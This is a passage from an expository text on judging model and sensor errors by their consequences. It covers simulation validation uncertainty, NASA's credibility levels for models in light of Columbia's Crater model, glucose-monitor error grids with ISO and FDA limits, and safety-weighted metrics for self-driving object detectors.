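The model's own error then probably lies between E − u_val and E + u_val.

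Suppose a simulation gives 105 and the measurement is 100, with uncertainties of 2 for the numerical solution, 3 for the inputs and 6 for the measurement. The combined uncertainty is √(4 + 9 + 36) = 7. The difference of 5 is smaller than 7, so the uncertainties alone could account for it.

The model may still be in error, and its error probably lies between −2 and 12. If the numbers are depths of damage, the model may overstate the damage by up to 12 or understate it by up to 2. An engineer who subtracted 5 as a "known conservative error" would be relying on an error that the test had not established. If the errors follow a bell curve, the range from −2 to 12 will contain the true error only about two-thirds of the time. A range twice as wide, from −9 to 19, will contain it about 95 per cent of the time.

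A more precise measurement can make the same model look worse. If the measurement uncertainty falls from 6 to 1, the combined uncertainty falls to 3.7, so the difference of 5 is now larger than the noise, and the model's error probably lies between 1.3 and 8.7. If the measurement uncertainty is 30, the combined uncertainty is 30.2, and even a simulation result of 130 would differ from the measurement by less than the noise.

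An acceptance rule that passes any model whose difference is smaller than the noise would therefore make it easier for a model to pass when the measurements are worse. It would be safer to set a limit for the whole range of possible error. If the decision can tolerate an error of 10, the model fails with the original measurement, because its error could be 12, but passes with the better one, because its error is probably no more than 8.7.

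These results apply only to the conditions of the test. Under V&V 20, engineers must judge how far they hold under other conditions. Engineers could compare Crater's prediction for a small piece of foam with a measured hole, but for a piece of 1,200 cubic inches they had a prediction (*S*) and no measurement (*D*). More detailed computer codes could handle larger debris, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them because checking them against test results would have taken too long.

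### The levels in NASA-STD-7009B

NASA developed a standard for its models partly in response to the Board's findings. The current edition, *Standard for Models and Simulations* (NASA-STD-7009B, 2024), grades a model from 0 to 4 on each of eleven factors. Five concern how people developed the model, including the data they used and whether they tested it. The other six concern a particular use of the model, including the quality of the inputs, how well the analysts understand the uncertainty, and how sensitive the results are to small changes.

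Two of the factors are especially relevant to Crater. The table gives their levels in simplified form.

| Level | Validation: comparison with reality | Use: fit between the model and the new task |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Agrees with the real system in its real environment, over the full range and for every output | Within the validated range and nearly identical to earlier uses |
| 3 | Agrees with the real system in a representative environment, for all important outputs | Within the range where the model solves its equations correctly, with minor differences from earlier uses |
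| 2 | Agrees with a similar system, for some important outputs | Within the limits where the model works at all, with moderate differences |
| 1 | The idea behind the model is sound | The right kind of model, but a first use or very different from earlier ones |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

A model reaches a level only if it meets every condition for that level. Crater's use on Columbia would probably have scored no higher than 1 for fit, because engineers had normally used it only for small debris, usually ice.

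How much NASA asks for depends on how critical the model is. The standard suggests judging this by the possible consequence of the decision and by the model's influence on it. A consequence is catastrophic if, for example, someone could die. A model's influence is controlling if no other information is available for the decision.

| Model's influence | Negligible consequence | Minor | Moderate | Significant | Catastrophic |
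|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | green | yellow | red | red | red |
| Significant | green | yellow | yellow | red | red |
| Moderate | green | yellow | yellow | yellow | red |
| Minor | green | green | green | yellow | yellow |
| Negligible | green | green | green | green | yellow |

Models in the red boxes are clear candidates for following the whole standard. The project's managers and NASA's technical authority decide together whether models in the yellow boxes should follow it. There is no pressing need for models in the green boxes to do so. Crater would have been in a red box, because lives were at stake and the engineers had little evidence besides Crater itself and damage on earlier flights.

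This matrix combines severity with how much the decision depends on the model, whereas most definitions of risk combine severity with probability. That makes sense for deciding how carefully to check a model, because people may not know how likely it is to be wrong until they have checked it.

The standard requires engineers to verify and validate their models, but it doesn't set a minimum level for any factor. Each project sets its own thresholds based on how critical the model is, and must report any factor that falls short. Some requirements in an earlier edition covered only documentation. NASA explained in its software handbook that engineers could meet these by clearly stating that they had done nothing.

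The rule most relevant to Columbia now requires engineers who use a model outside its tested range to attach a warning to the results that gives the limit, how far they exceeded it, and how this could affect the results. For Crater, the warning might have read, "Tested up to 3 cubic inches, used at 1,200, effect on accuracy unknown." Reports to decision makers must also include an estimate of the uncertainty or a clear statement that no estimate exists. These requirements might have helped at the managers' meeting, where nobody mentioned the tested range. But the engineers already knew Crater's limits, and a written warning helps only if decision makers read it.

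### Do the levels measure care or error?

ESRD, a company that sells simulation software, describes NASA's charts of these levels as "ordinal assessments of process maturity". "Ordinal" means that the levels rank models without showing how far apart they are. The criticism is that the levels measure how carefully people built and checked a model, not how wrong it is.

ESRD has a commercial interest in the subject, but much of NASA's text supports this reading. NASA says that nobody can assess credibility directly, so the standard grades factors that contribute to it. The scale runs from no supporting information to "gold-standard" evidence and rigour. Some of the factors, such as technical review and process management, don't involve the size of the error.

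The criticism is less fair to the validation factor, because a model has to agree with some kind of test or with a more detailed model to score above level 1. But each project decides what counts as agreement. One project might accept errors of 2 per cent and another errors of 20 per cent, and both models could score a 4. At a minimum, the uncertainty ranges of the simulation and the measurement have to overlap. A simulation result of 130 would meet that condition if the measurement were 100 ± 30.

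A very accurate model can also get a 0 if nobody has recorded how it was tested. This would be unfair as a measure of error, but it is reasonable in a safety decision because the people who rely on the model cannot know that it is accurate. Crater also lacked evidence. Its prediction for the foam might have been close to the truth or far from it, because nobody had done the test needed to measure its error.

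The levels are therefore most useful alongside an estimate of the error, as a guide to how far to trust that estimate. SmartSE's industry white paper *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025) similarly presents its own credibility level as a qualitative link between engineers and the managers who make decisions. NASA's standard calls for both a level and an error estimate, although it allows engineers to report that they have no estimate of the uncertainty.

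NASA also warns against combining the levels of different factors, which would produce the kind of compensatory score that Temple criticized. A model that scored 4 on four of the development factors and 0 on validation would average 3.2 and rank above a model that scored 3 on all five. A project can avoid this by setting a separate threshold for each factor and rejecting any model that falls below one, but the standard leaves that choice to the project.

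NASA (2025) has since added guidance on AI models to the handbook that accompanies the standard. The tested range may be much harder to define for a trained network than for Crater, which had only a few inputs. The foam's diameter alone showed that it was outside Crater's range. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels gives a network 268,203 input values. Each value can be within its usual range even if the picture is unlike anything in the tests, so a network that erred on the safe side in those tests may not do so for that picture.

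## Glucose monitors and the grading of errors by clinical risk

NASA leaves each project to decide how large an error it can tolerate. For the blood glucose monitors that people with diabetes use, standards bodies and regulators set the tolerances, and some of these depend on what a patient would do after a wrong reading.

Many people with diabetes take insulin, which lowers glucose. A common target range for glucose is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dl). Below 70 the patient usually needs sugar, because low glucose can quickly cause confusion, unconsciousness or death, and more insulin would lower it further. High glucose does harm mostly over years, although a very high level is also an emergency.

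Suppose a device reads 25 mg/dl too high at three different true values.

| True value | Reading | What the patient needs | What the patient does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 85 | sugar | nothing |
| 130 | 155 | nothing | nothing |
| 300 | 325 | insulin | takes slightly too much insulin |

The error at 60 is dangerous because it hides the need for sugar. The error at 300 leads to a little too much insulin, but glucose that starts at 300 has to fall a long way before it is too low. The direction of the error also matters. A patient at 85 whose device shows 60 eats some unneeded sugar, which is much less harmful than a patient at 60 being shown 85.

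Measuring errors as percentages solves part of the problem, since an error of 25 mg/dl is 42 per cent of a true value of 60 but only 8 per cent of 300. But a device that shows 90 when the true value is 65 and one that shows 180 when it is 130 are both 38 per cent too high, though only the first error hides a need for treatment.

### From zones to a continuous score

An error grid is a chart that grades a glucose monitor's errors by clinical risk. Each test of the monitor gives one point, with the true value on the horizontal axis and the monitor's reading on the vertical axis. Zones on the chart group the points by what would happen to a patient who acted on the reading.

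William Clarke and colleagues published the first well-known grid in 1987. *Noninvasive Glucose Sensing In Vivo*, a review of measuring methods, describes its five zones:

- Zone A: the reading is within 20 per cent of the true value.
- Zone B: the error is larger but doesn't lead to the wrong treatment.
- Zone C: the error leads to unnecessary treatment.
- Zone D: the error hides a high or low value that needs treatment.
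- Zone E: a low value looks high or a high value looks low, so the patient does the opposite of what is needed.

Clarke's grid has some abrupt borders. Zone A also includes any reading below 70 when the true value is below 70, because the patient takes sugar either way. If the true value is 50, a reading of 69 is in Zone A, but a reading of 71 is in Zone D.

Joan Parkes and colleagues developed another grid in 1994 from a survey of 100 endocrinologists and published it in 2000. It is also called the consensus error grid. Its zones run from no effect on treatment to dangerous consequences. It has separate versions for type 1 and type 2 diabetes because, as *The Progress of Glucose Monitoring* explains, people with type 2 can tolerate larger errors.

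The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later asked for a new grid. It was handling recalls of inaccurate meters and wanted to know how dangerous each one was, the physician David Klonoff said in Healio's *New error grid better tailored to assess CGM accuracy* (2025). In *The surveillance error grid* (2014), Klonoff, Lias and colleagues argued that the older grids were based on outdated medical practice, and replaced the grids' zones with a continuous score.

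Kovatchev, Wakeman and Breton (2014), in *Computing the Surveillance Error Grid Analysis*, explain how 206 clinicians' opinions became that score:

1. Each clinician considered two of four typical patients, two with type 1 diabetes and two with type 2. This gave 412 responses.
2. For each patient, the clinician wrote down the range of glucose values that called for each of five actions: emergency treatment for low glucose, sugar by mouth, no action, insulin or exercise and less food, and emergency treatment for high glucose.
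3. The clinician rated the risk of taking the action that the reading suggested instead of the one that the true value required, from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme).
4. The researchers averaged all the ratings for every pair of whole numbers from 20 to 600. That is 581 × 581, or 337,561 scores.

One clinician's answers divide the chart into 25 blocks with sharp edges. The average across clinicians is smoother because they put the edges in different places. Suppose three clinicians would give sugar when glucose is below 60, below 70 and below 80 respectively, and each rates a failure to give it as 2.

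| True value | Reading | Three ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 75 | 0, 2, 0 | 0.67 |
| 65 | 85 | 0, 2, 2 | 1.33 |
| 55 | 85 | 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 |

With 412 responses, the steps become too small to see. Kovatchev and colleagues' software sorts the scores into eight bands, from "none" (0.5 or less) to "extreme" (above 3.5). It also counts overestimates and underestimates separately, because overestimates can lead to low glucose and underestimates to high glucose.

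### The grid of 2024

Continuous glucose monitors measure glucose in the fluid between cells with a sensor under the skin, so the user doesn't have to prick a finger for each reading. According to Klonoff, they had no agreed error grid until 2024. That year Klonoff, Freckmann and colleagues published a grid for both fingerstick meters and continuous monitors in *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix*. A panel of 89 experts smoothed the borders of the 2014 grid into straight lines and returned to five zones, from A (no risk) to E (extreme risk). On data from 18 meters, 2.6 per cent of the points moved from Zone A to Zone B and the same share the other way.

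They also compared the share of readings in Zone A with the mean relative error, the measure that many manufacturers quote. This is the average size of the difference between each reading and the true value, as a percentage of the true value. Across 22 studies of meters and nine of continuous monitors, a device with 90 per cent of its readings in Zone A had a mean relative error of about 10 per cent. For each extra percentage point in Zone A, the error was about 0.33 percentage points lower.

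The conversion suggests that the two measures usually rank devices in much the same order. It can't hold for very accurate devices, though, because it gives a mean error of nearly 7 per cent even when every reading is in Zone A. Zone A is so wide that the share of readings inside it does little to distinguish very accurate devices from one another.

The wider zones distinguish even less between levels of accuracy. In *Accuracy of a novel calibratable real-time continuous glucose monitoring device*, which used the Parkes grid, the share of readings in Zone A was 70 per cent for a standard monitor, 68 per cent for a modified version before calibration and 88 per cent after it. Adding Zone B brought all three to about 99 per cent. *Accuracy of continuous glucose monitoring during noncardiac surgery* found a mean relative error of 15.3 per cent, well above 10, but put more than 98 per cent of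 the values in the low-to-moderate risk zones of the 2024 grid. Whether a monitor looks good on a grid can therefore depend on which zones are combined.

A continuous monitor also shows whether glucose is rising or falling, and a point on a grid can't show errors in this trend. The 2024 publication adds a separate matrix with five risk categories for trends. Healio reports that slightly understating a change counts as mild risk and slightly overstating it as moderate. Greatly understating a rise counts as high risk and greatly overstating it as extreme. A patient who believes that glucose is rising fast may take insulin for a rise that isn't happening. In the test data, 73 per cent of the monitors' trends matched the true ones, and none of the others was an extreme over- or underestimate.

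### The ISO standard for meters

The main international standard for fingerstick meters is ISO's *In vitro diagnostic test systems* (2013), usually known by its number, ISO 15197. It has two accuracy requirements:

- At least 95 per cent of readings must be within 15 mg/dl of the laboratory value if that value is below 100, and within 15 per cent of it otherwise.
- At least 99 per cent of readings must be in Zones A and B of the Parkes grid.

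ISO (2013) described the change from the 2003 edition as tightening the main tolerance from 20 to 15 per cent. The older edition also set no limit on the error in the worst 5 per cent of readings. The grid requirement now covers four-fifths of those, and the remaining 1 per cent of all readings can fall anywhere, including Zone E.

ISO confirmed the 2013 edition in 2018, and it is still current. A draft replacement for committee members, ISO's *In vitro diagnostic test systems* (2026), went to a ballot in January 2026.

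The grid requirement seems to be the easier of the two to meet. *Accuracy and precision of four main glucometers*, a study of meters used in a sub-Saharan African country, found that none of the four consistently met the technical limits, but two met ISO's requirement for the Parkes grid. Those two failed because of the ordinary tolerance, so they would have failed even without the grid requirement.

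Kovatchev and colleagues compared the two approaches by simulating a meter that only just met ISO's 95 per cent limit. Of its 3,334 readings, 3.2 per cent scored above 0.5 on the 2014 grid, and they suggested rejecting any meter that reached this percentage. Because the new limit is based on a meter at ISO's borderline, meters with a similar pattern of errors will mostly pass both limits or fail both.

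They also proposed treating every reading in the "great" or "extreme" bands as a failure for regulators to investigate. This rule could change more verdicts, because their borderline meter had one such reading. A simulated meter with 25 per cent of its readings outside the ISO tolerance had eight such readings.

Passing a test once doesn't guarantee that later products will pass. The Diabetes Technology Society bought 18 meters in the United States and tested each three times, with tolerances similar to ISO's. Klonoff and colleagues reported in 2017 that six passed all three tests. Abbott, which makes glucose monitors, paid for the programme.

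### The FDA's percentage bands and hard limits

The 2013 ISO standard excludes continuous monitors. In 2018, the US FDA created a category for integrated continuous glucose monitors, whose readings can go straight to other devices, including insulin pumps. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) added the category's requirements to federal regulations. The table gives the limits for adults, which depend on the monitor's reading rather than the true value.

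| Monitor's reading | Share with a small error | Share without a very large error | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | more than 85% within 15 mg/dl | more than 98% within 40 mg/dl | never when the true value is above 180 |
| 70 to 180 | more than 70% within 15% | more than 99% within 40% | none |
| Above 180 | more than 80% within 15% | more than 99% within 40% | never when the true value is below 70 |

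More than 87 per cent of all readings must also be within 20 per cent of the true value. For trends, no more than 1 per cent of readings may show glucose rising by more than 1 mg/dl per minute when it is actually falling by more than 2, and the same limit applies in reverse. A patient at 110 mg/dl whose glucose is falling by 2 mg/dl per minute reaches 70 in twenty minutes, and a monitor that wrongly shows a rise could delay the patient from eating for most of that time.

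The percentages apply to lower confidence limits, so the manufacturer's study must show with 95 per cent confidence that the true share is higher. With 200 independent readings below 70 mg/dl, about 90 per cent would have to be within 15 mg/dl to pass the 85 per cent limit.

The hard limits essentially forbid the errors in Clarke's Zone E, which would lead the patient to do the opposite of what is needed. Errors that only hide a low value have no such limit. A reading of 90 at a true value of 65 is within 40 per cent, so it counts the same as a reading of 180 at 130. But the FDA requires the label to give the monitor's accuracy in five ranges of true glucose, and its rate of missed alerts if it has alerts, so doctors can check for this weakness.

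In *Importance of FDA-Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitors to Ensure Accuracy*, Klonoff, Gabbay and colleagues (2024) call the FDA's accuracy standard for integrated continuous glucose monitors the strictest of any regulator. They list six models that met it, all made by Abbott or Dexcom. Europe has had no accuracy standard specific to continuous monitors, but experts there have proposed one that draws heavily on the FDA's.

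### Two monitors with the same average error

An invented example shows what a hard limit adds. Two monitors each give 3,000 readings in a study, including 1,000 above 180, and both meet the trend limits.

Monitor A is wrong by 10 per cent in every reading. Monitor B is wrong by 9.8 per cent in 2,997 of 3,000 readings, but in the other three it shows 186 when the true value is 60, an error of 210 per cent.

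| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean relative error | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Readings within 15% of the true value | 100% | 99.9% |
| Readings above 180 that are within 40% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Readings above 180 when the true value is below 70 | 0 | 3 |
| Result under the FDA's limits | pass | fail |

Monitor B meets all the percentage limits, even after allowing for statistical uncertainty. It fails only because three patients with dangerously low glucose would have seen a reading that called for insulin. Its slightly better performance in the other 2,997 cases can't make up for this. If the same results had come from two fingerstick meters, both would have met ISO's two requirements, because ISO allows 1 per cent of readings outside Zones A and B.

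How well a study can test a hard limit depends on how many readings it includes. If a monitor gives 1,000 readings above 180 without a forbidden error, the true rate of such errors could still be about 3 in 1,000. A monitor that reports every five minutes gives 288 readings a day. If a quarter of them are above 180, an error rate of 3 in 1,000 would produce a forbidden reading about once every five days.

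Hard limits also penalize thorough testing. A monitor that makes a forbidden error once in every 10,000 readings above 180 has about a 90 per cent chance of passing a study with 1,000 such readings, but only a 14 per cent chance with 20,000. By contrast, a larger study helps a good monitor meet the percentage limits, because the confidence limits become narrower. A regulator could remove the penalty by requiring a minimum number of readings and setting a maximum rate for forbidden errors, such as 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence. That would mean allowing some forbidden errors and having to justify the chosen rate.

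### What the ratings rest on

The scores on the error grids are opinions about harm, not based on experiments that gave patients wrong readings and recorded what happened. Kovatchev and colleagues cite computer simulations of patients in which most measures of glucose control began to get worse once the permitted meter error passed a threshold between 10 and 15 per cent. These results roughly support the 15 per cent tolerance, but they don't show whether a particular error deserves a score of 2 or 3.

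An average also hides disagreement between the clinicians. A score of 2 could mean that everyone considered an error moderately risky, or that half of them saw no risk and half saw extreme risk. A regulator might want to treat the second case more cautiously, but the average doesn't distinguish the two. In the earlier example, the score of 0.67 was the average for three clinicians, one who thought a reading of 75 meant the patient needed sugar and two who saw no harm in the error.

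*The surveillance error grid* (2014) reports no significant differences between clinicians who treated adults and those who treated children. Clinicians inside and outside the United States drew some borders differently, but the panel considered the differences too small to justify separate grids. The borders were also consistent for patients with type 1 and type 2 diabetes, whom Parkes had separated.

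A grid also assumes a particular treatment, so it may not suit other patients. *The hypoglycaemia error grid* presents a new one for children with congenital hyperinsulinism, whose bodies make too much insulin. British specialists rated hypothetical errors from "none" to "severe", and the researchers averaged their ratings for 10,000 pairs of values. They set the threshold for low glucose at 63 mg/dl instead of 70. *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia* reports that no grid exists for newborns. It used the Parkes grid but warned that this might misjudge the accuracy newborns need.

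The grids also leave out the chance that the patient will act on a wrong reading. The clinicians rated the harm of the wrong action as if the patient would take it. Kovatchev and colleagues point out that people often don't, because they also rely on experience and the situation. Someone who feels shaky and sweaty may distrust a normal reading and prick a finger to check.

### When software gives the insulin

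An automated insulin delivery system takes readings from a continuous monitor and adjusts the dose through a pump, often without asking the user. The software can't notice symptoms, such as shakiness, that might lead a user to doubt a reading. Unless its designers have given it a way to recognize bad readings, it acts on all of them, so the clinicians' assumption that a wrong reading leads to a wrong action becomes more accurate. Their other assumption, that there are five separate actions, becomes less accurate because a pump can change the dose by small amounts.

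This makes small errors more important. Torimoto and Okada (2026), in *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems*, warn that an error of 15 to 20 mg/dl can now lead to too much insulin or a missed low, though they don't cite a study that measures how often this happens. The FDA's tolerance of 15 per cent allows an error of 27 mg/dl at a true value of 180, so the errors they warn about can fall within it.

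Errors that always go in the same direction are a particular problem. Suppose the software's target is a reading of 110 mg/dl and the sensor always reads 25 mg/dl too high. The software will adjust the insulin until the monitor shows 110, but the true value will then be 85. A person would take no action at either value, so the 2014 grid's method assigns this error little or no risk, however many times it recurs. Yet the patient spends the whole day 25 mg/dl closer to a low than intended. If a walk then lowers glucose by 20 mg/dl, the true value is 65 and the monitor shows 90.

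A monitor can meet the FDA's percentages even if some of its sensors have this fault. Suppose one sensor in ten always reads 25 mg/dl too high and the rest are accurate. In a large study, about 90 per cent of all readings are within the tolerances, so the monitor can pass. But a patient who gets a faulty sensor has wrong readings until it is replaced. The regulation requires manufacturers to control the quality of their production, but its accuracy percentages apply to the pooled readings, not to each sensor.

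The FDA recognizes a risk specific to automated dosing, which is that a glucose monitor may not be accurate enough for the dosing system connected to it. To address this risk, the FDA calls for secure and reliable data transmission, a study of whether users can operate the monitor safely, and detailed performance data on the label, but it doesn't add stricter accuracy limits. This leaves much of the judgement about whether the monitor is accurate enough to whoever combines it with a particular pump and program.

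FDA can also restrict what a monitor may do. It defines one product category under the regulation as monitors that may send readings to automated dosing systems. Another category covers monitors for people who make each treatment decision themselves, and FDA says these are not intended for automated dosing. The regulation's numerical accuracy limits apply to both categories, so a monitor can meet them without being cleared for every use.

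Researchers have also used error grids to judge trained models that predict glucose. In *Machine learning-based glucose prediction*, more than 99.9 per cent of predictions 15 minutes ahead for people with type 2 diabetes had a risk score of 1 or less. For predictions an hour ahead, the share was between 98.4 and 99.2 per cent. Predictions with larger errors were more often too low than too high, which is less dangerous if someone uses them to decide on insulin.

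*Blood Glucose Prediction with Variance Estimation Using Recurrent Neural Networks* went further and turned the 2014 grid into a single score for a neural network:

SE = (1/*T*) × Σ *e*(*y_t*, *ŷ_t*).

Here *y_t* is the true glucose at time *t*, *ŷ_t* is the prediction, *e* is the grid's risk score for that pair, and *T* is the number of predictions. The average score accounts for clinical risk, but it is compensatory, so many harmless predictions can offset a few extreme errors. A developer who wanted to use such a network for insulin dosing could compare versions by their average score and reject any version that makes an error in the "extreme" band.

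## Perception errors in driving and mobile robots

A glucose monitor reports one number at a time, so clinicians could score every possible error in advance on an error grid. A self-driving car has to find every nearby road user several times a second. The harm from an error depends on where the object is, how fast it is moving and where the car is going.

### What average precision counts

A detector is a trained network that draws a box around each object it finds in data from cameras or lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. It also gives each box a confidence score. Testers compare the boxes with the objects that people have marked in the recordings. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a marked object enough, or if their centres are close enough.

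Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Accepting boxes with lower confidence usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve. Testers compute it for each class of object, such as cars or pedestrians, and usually report the mean over the classes as the main score.

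This calculation does not use an object's position relative to the car. Suppose the test recordings contain 2,000 pedestrians and 2,000 cars. Missing a pedestrian who is stepping into the road ten metres ahead lowers the recall for pedestrians by 0.05 percentage points, the same amount by which missing a parked car 50 metres behind lowers the recall for cars.

The nuScenes dataset, a public collection of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, has a more elaborate score, the nuScenes Detection Score. Half of it is mean average precision. The other half measures how accurately the detector estimates position, size, heading and speed, among other things, but only for the objects it has found, so the score still treats the pedestrian and the parked car alike.

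### Comparing plans instead of objects

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring a detector by how much its errors change the car's plan. They trained a network, the planner, on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths. From a map and the objects detected over the previous two seconds, it estimates the probability that the car will be in each small square of road at each moment over roughly the next four seconds. The planner runs once with the real objects and once with the detector's. The score is

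PKL = Σ_t Σ_x *p_t*(*x*) × ln(*p_t*(*x*) / *q_t*(*x*)),

where *p_t*(*x*) is the probability of square *x* at time *t* given the real objects, and *q_t*(*x*) is the same probability given the detected ones. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

As a simplified example, suppose a planner has only two possible plans and, given the real objects, assigns a probability of 90 per cent to driving on and 10 per cent to stopping. If the detector reports a car ahead that isn't there, the probabilities might become 10 and 90 per cent, which scores 1.76. Missing a parked car far behind might change them only to 88 and 12 per cent, which scores 0.002.

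When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles from each scene, the planner-based penalty was larger if the vehicles were near or fast, while the nuScenes score hardly changed. They also showed online workers 75 scenes in which the two scores differed on which set of errors was more dangerous. The workers agreed with the planner-based score in 79 per cent of 730 responses. This is modest evidence about safety, since the workers weren't experts and some of their comments suggested they had misunderstood the task.

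A large change of plan isn't always dangerous, however. If the detector misses a pedestrian the car should stop for, the probabilities might go from 90 per cent for stopping to 90 per cent for driving on. That change scores 1.76, the same as stopping for a car that isn't there. The score also depends on the planner, and *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns against comparing scores from different planners.

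Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether such scores predict how well a car drives. They put 16 lidar detectors into the same simulated car and drove it along 36 routes. Ignoring the sign, the correlation with the number of collisions was 0.907 for the nuScenes score, 0.903 for average precision, and only 0.770 for the average distance between the plans made with real and detected objects. This last measure relies on the same idea as the score of Philion and colleagues, but is not the same score.

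Average precision with extra weight for nearby objects predicted collisions best, with a correlation of 0.955. The same weighting made the score worse at predicting overall driving performance, which also counts how much of the route the car completes. A cautious car hits fewer objects but may complete less of the route. All the results come from one planner and 16 detectors, which were eight designs each saved halfway through training and at the end. Some of the high correlations may therefore reflect large differences in the detectors' general quality, which almost any score would pick up.

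### Measuring the effort to avoid a collision

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, do without a planner and calculate how hard the car would have to brake or steer. They use three measures:

- Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is for missed objects. It is the hardest braking that the car would have needed at any moment while the detector was missing the object.
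- False Speed Reduction (FSR) is for objects that aren't there. It is the average braking that the false object calls for, multiplied by how long it lasts.
- Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA) is for both. It is the smallest sideways acceleration that would steer the car clear.

For an object moving at a constant speed, the braking needed is

a = (Δv)² / (2 × (R − Δv × t)),

where Δv is the speed at which the car is closing in, R is the distance and t is the reaction time, which the study sets at 0.3 seconds. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary object. From 100 metres away it needs to brake at 1.2 m/s², from 50 metres at 2.5 and from 20 metres at 7.3. The full calculation for missed objects also allows for an object that is itself speeding up or slowing down. The study caps the braking at 10 m/s², about the most a car can manage.

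To steer around the object, the car needs sideways room equal to half the combined width of the two vehicles, plus a safety margin. With the study's figures, this is 2.3 metres. If the object is already 0.7 metres to one side, the car must move another 1.6 metres. Doing so in two seconds requires a sideways acceleration of 2 × 1.6 / 2², or 0.8 m/s².

The study sorts the results into four grades:

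| Grade | MDR (m/s²) | FSR (m/s) | LEA (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | below 2 | below 1 | below 1 |
| Moderate | 2 to 4 | 1 to 2.5 | 1 to 2 |
| Critical | 4 to 6 | 2.5 to 5 | 2 to 4 |
| Imminent | above 6 | above 5 | above 4 |

Measuring braking and steering separately can change how severe an error appears. In one scene, a detector missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for 38 frames, or about 19 seconds. The braking measure reached its cap, but a gentle lane change at 0.5 m/s² would have avoided the vehicle.

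FSR is more useful for ranking false objects than for estimating how much a car would slow down. The recordings come from cars that never reacted to the false object, so FSR calculates the braking needed in each frame as if the car hadn't already slowed down. The average also leaves out frames that need no braking, while the duration includes them. A false object that lasts ten seconds and requires braking at 2 m/s² during only one of them would score 20 m/s, though braking for that second would slow the car by only 2 m/s. The worst case in the study scored 200 m/s (720 km/h), which is faster than any ordinary car can go.

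### How many errors were dangerous?

Kaul and colleagues tested three systems on the validation sets of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another public collection of drives. AB3DMOT and CenterPoint use lidar, and BEVFusion combines lidar with cameras. The researchers counted errors for cars and trucks by track, where a track is one object followed from frame to frame.

Kaul and colleagues report that on nuScenes, 70 to 84 per cent of missed tracks were safe under MDR and 76 to 93 per cent of false tracks were safe under FSR. Of all tracks, 98 to 99 per cent were safe under LEA. They conclude that raw error counts substantially overestimate risk.

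The range for missed tracks doesn't match the study's counts. For every system and both vehicle types on nuScenes, at least 21 per cent of missed tracks had an MDR of 4 m/s² or more, so at most 79 per cent can have been safe. The general conclusion still holds, because about 77 per cent of all missed tracks on nuScenes were below the critical level.

The counts of imminent danger, on the other hand, are upper bounds. The study first discards any object that couldn't meet the car within five seconds, but this filter is based only on how vehicles can move, without regard to lanes or road edges. An oncoming car on the far side of the road can therefore be counted as requiring emergency braking. About 90 per cent of the missed cars on nuScenes with an MDR at or above the critical level were outside the car's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side.

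A stricter filter, which checks only the most likely path of each vehicle, cut the number of missed tracks at or above the critical level from 2,946 to 47, but it might also discard a real danger, such as a car about to swerve. The true number is probably between 47 and 2,946, but nobody has checked the cases by hand or in a simulator. A map would help if the car could also determine which lane it is in. *EPSM* (2025) proposes a safety score that covers object detection and lane detection together, because errors in one can affect the danger from errors in the other.

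The label "missed" can also mislead. The study counts an object as missed if no box lies within two metres of it, so a box 2.1 metres away produces both a missed object and a false detection. A real planner might handle that error well.

### Does the ranking change?

Grading the errors rarely changed the order of the three systems. Ranking them by total effort (the sum of MDR or FSR over all tracks) gave the same order as counting errors in seven of eight comparisons, which covered two data sets, two vehicle types and two kinds of error. The exception was false car tracks on nuScenes, where CenterPoint made more errors than AB3DMOT, but they were milder or shorter. Even there, BEVFusion came first by both measures.

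| Cars in nuScenes | AB3DMOT | CenterPoint | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed tracks | 3,252 | 3,554 | 3,865 |
| Missed tracks with MDR of 4 or more | 696 | 764 | 919 |
| False tracks | 36,239 | 40,172 | 3,440 |
| False tracks with FSR of 2.5 or more | 4,816 | 3,468 | 454 |
| Total FSR (m/s) | 60,242 | 39,955 | 4,723 |

Choosing between two systems is harder when one misses fewer cars and the other reports fewer false ones. AB3DMOT missed 613 fewer tracks than BEVFusion but produced 32,799 more false ones. On these counts, AB3DMOT is the better choice only if a miss is more than about 54 times as bad as a false track. Counting only errors at or above the critical level lowers that threshold to about 20. A buyer who considers a miss 30 times as bad as a false track would therefore choose BEVFusion on the raw counts and AB3DMOT on the graded ones.

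That result depends on the filter, which lets in many vehicles on the wrong side of the road, and on the confidence level at which each system reports an object. The study used the same confidence setting for all three systems, but they assign confidence differently, so BEVFusion may report fewer objects only because of that setting. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and don't claim that any of the systems is better in general.

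A study of how detectors are trained gives stronger evidence of a changed choice. A box drawn too far away is more dangerous than one drawn too close, even if both overlap the real object equally. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a training score that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearer to the car. With the milder of its two settings, the near end of a truck, 8 metres away, counts 1.56 times as much as its centre at 10 metres, and the far end at 12 metres counts 0.69 times as much.

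They added this score to the training of SparseDrive, a network that both detects objects and plans the car's path. With the stronger setting, the collision rate of its plans on nuScenes, averaged over ten training runs, fell from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent. The nuScenes Detection Score also fell slightly, from 52.4 to 51.5 per cent. A developer who chose by that score would have kept the version whose plans led to more collisions.

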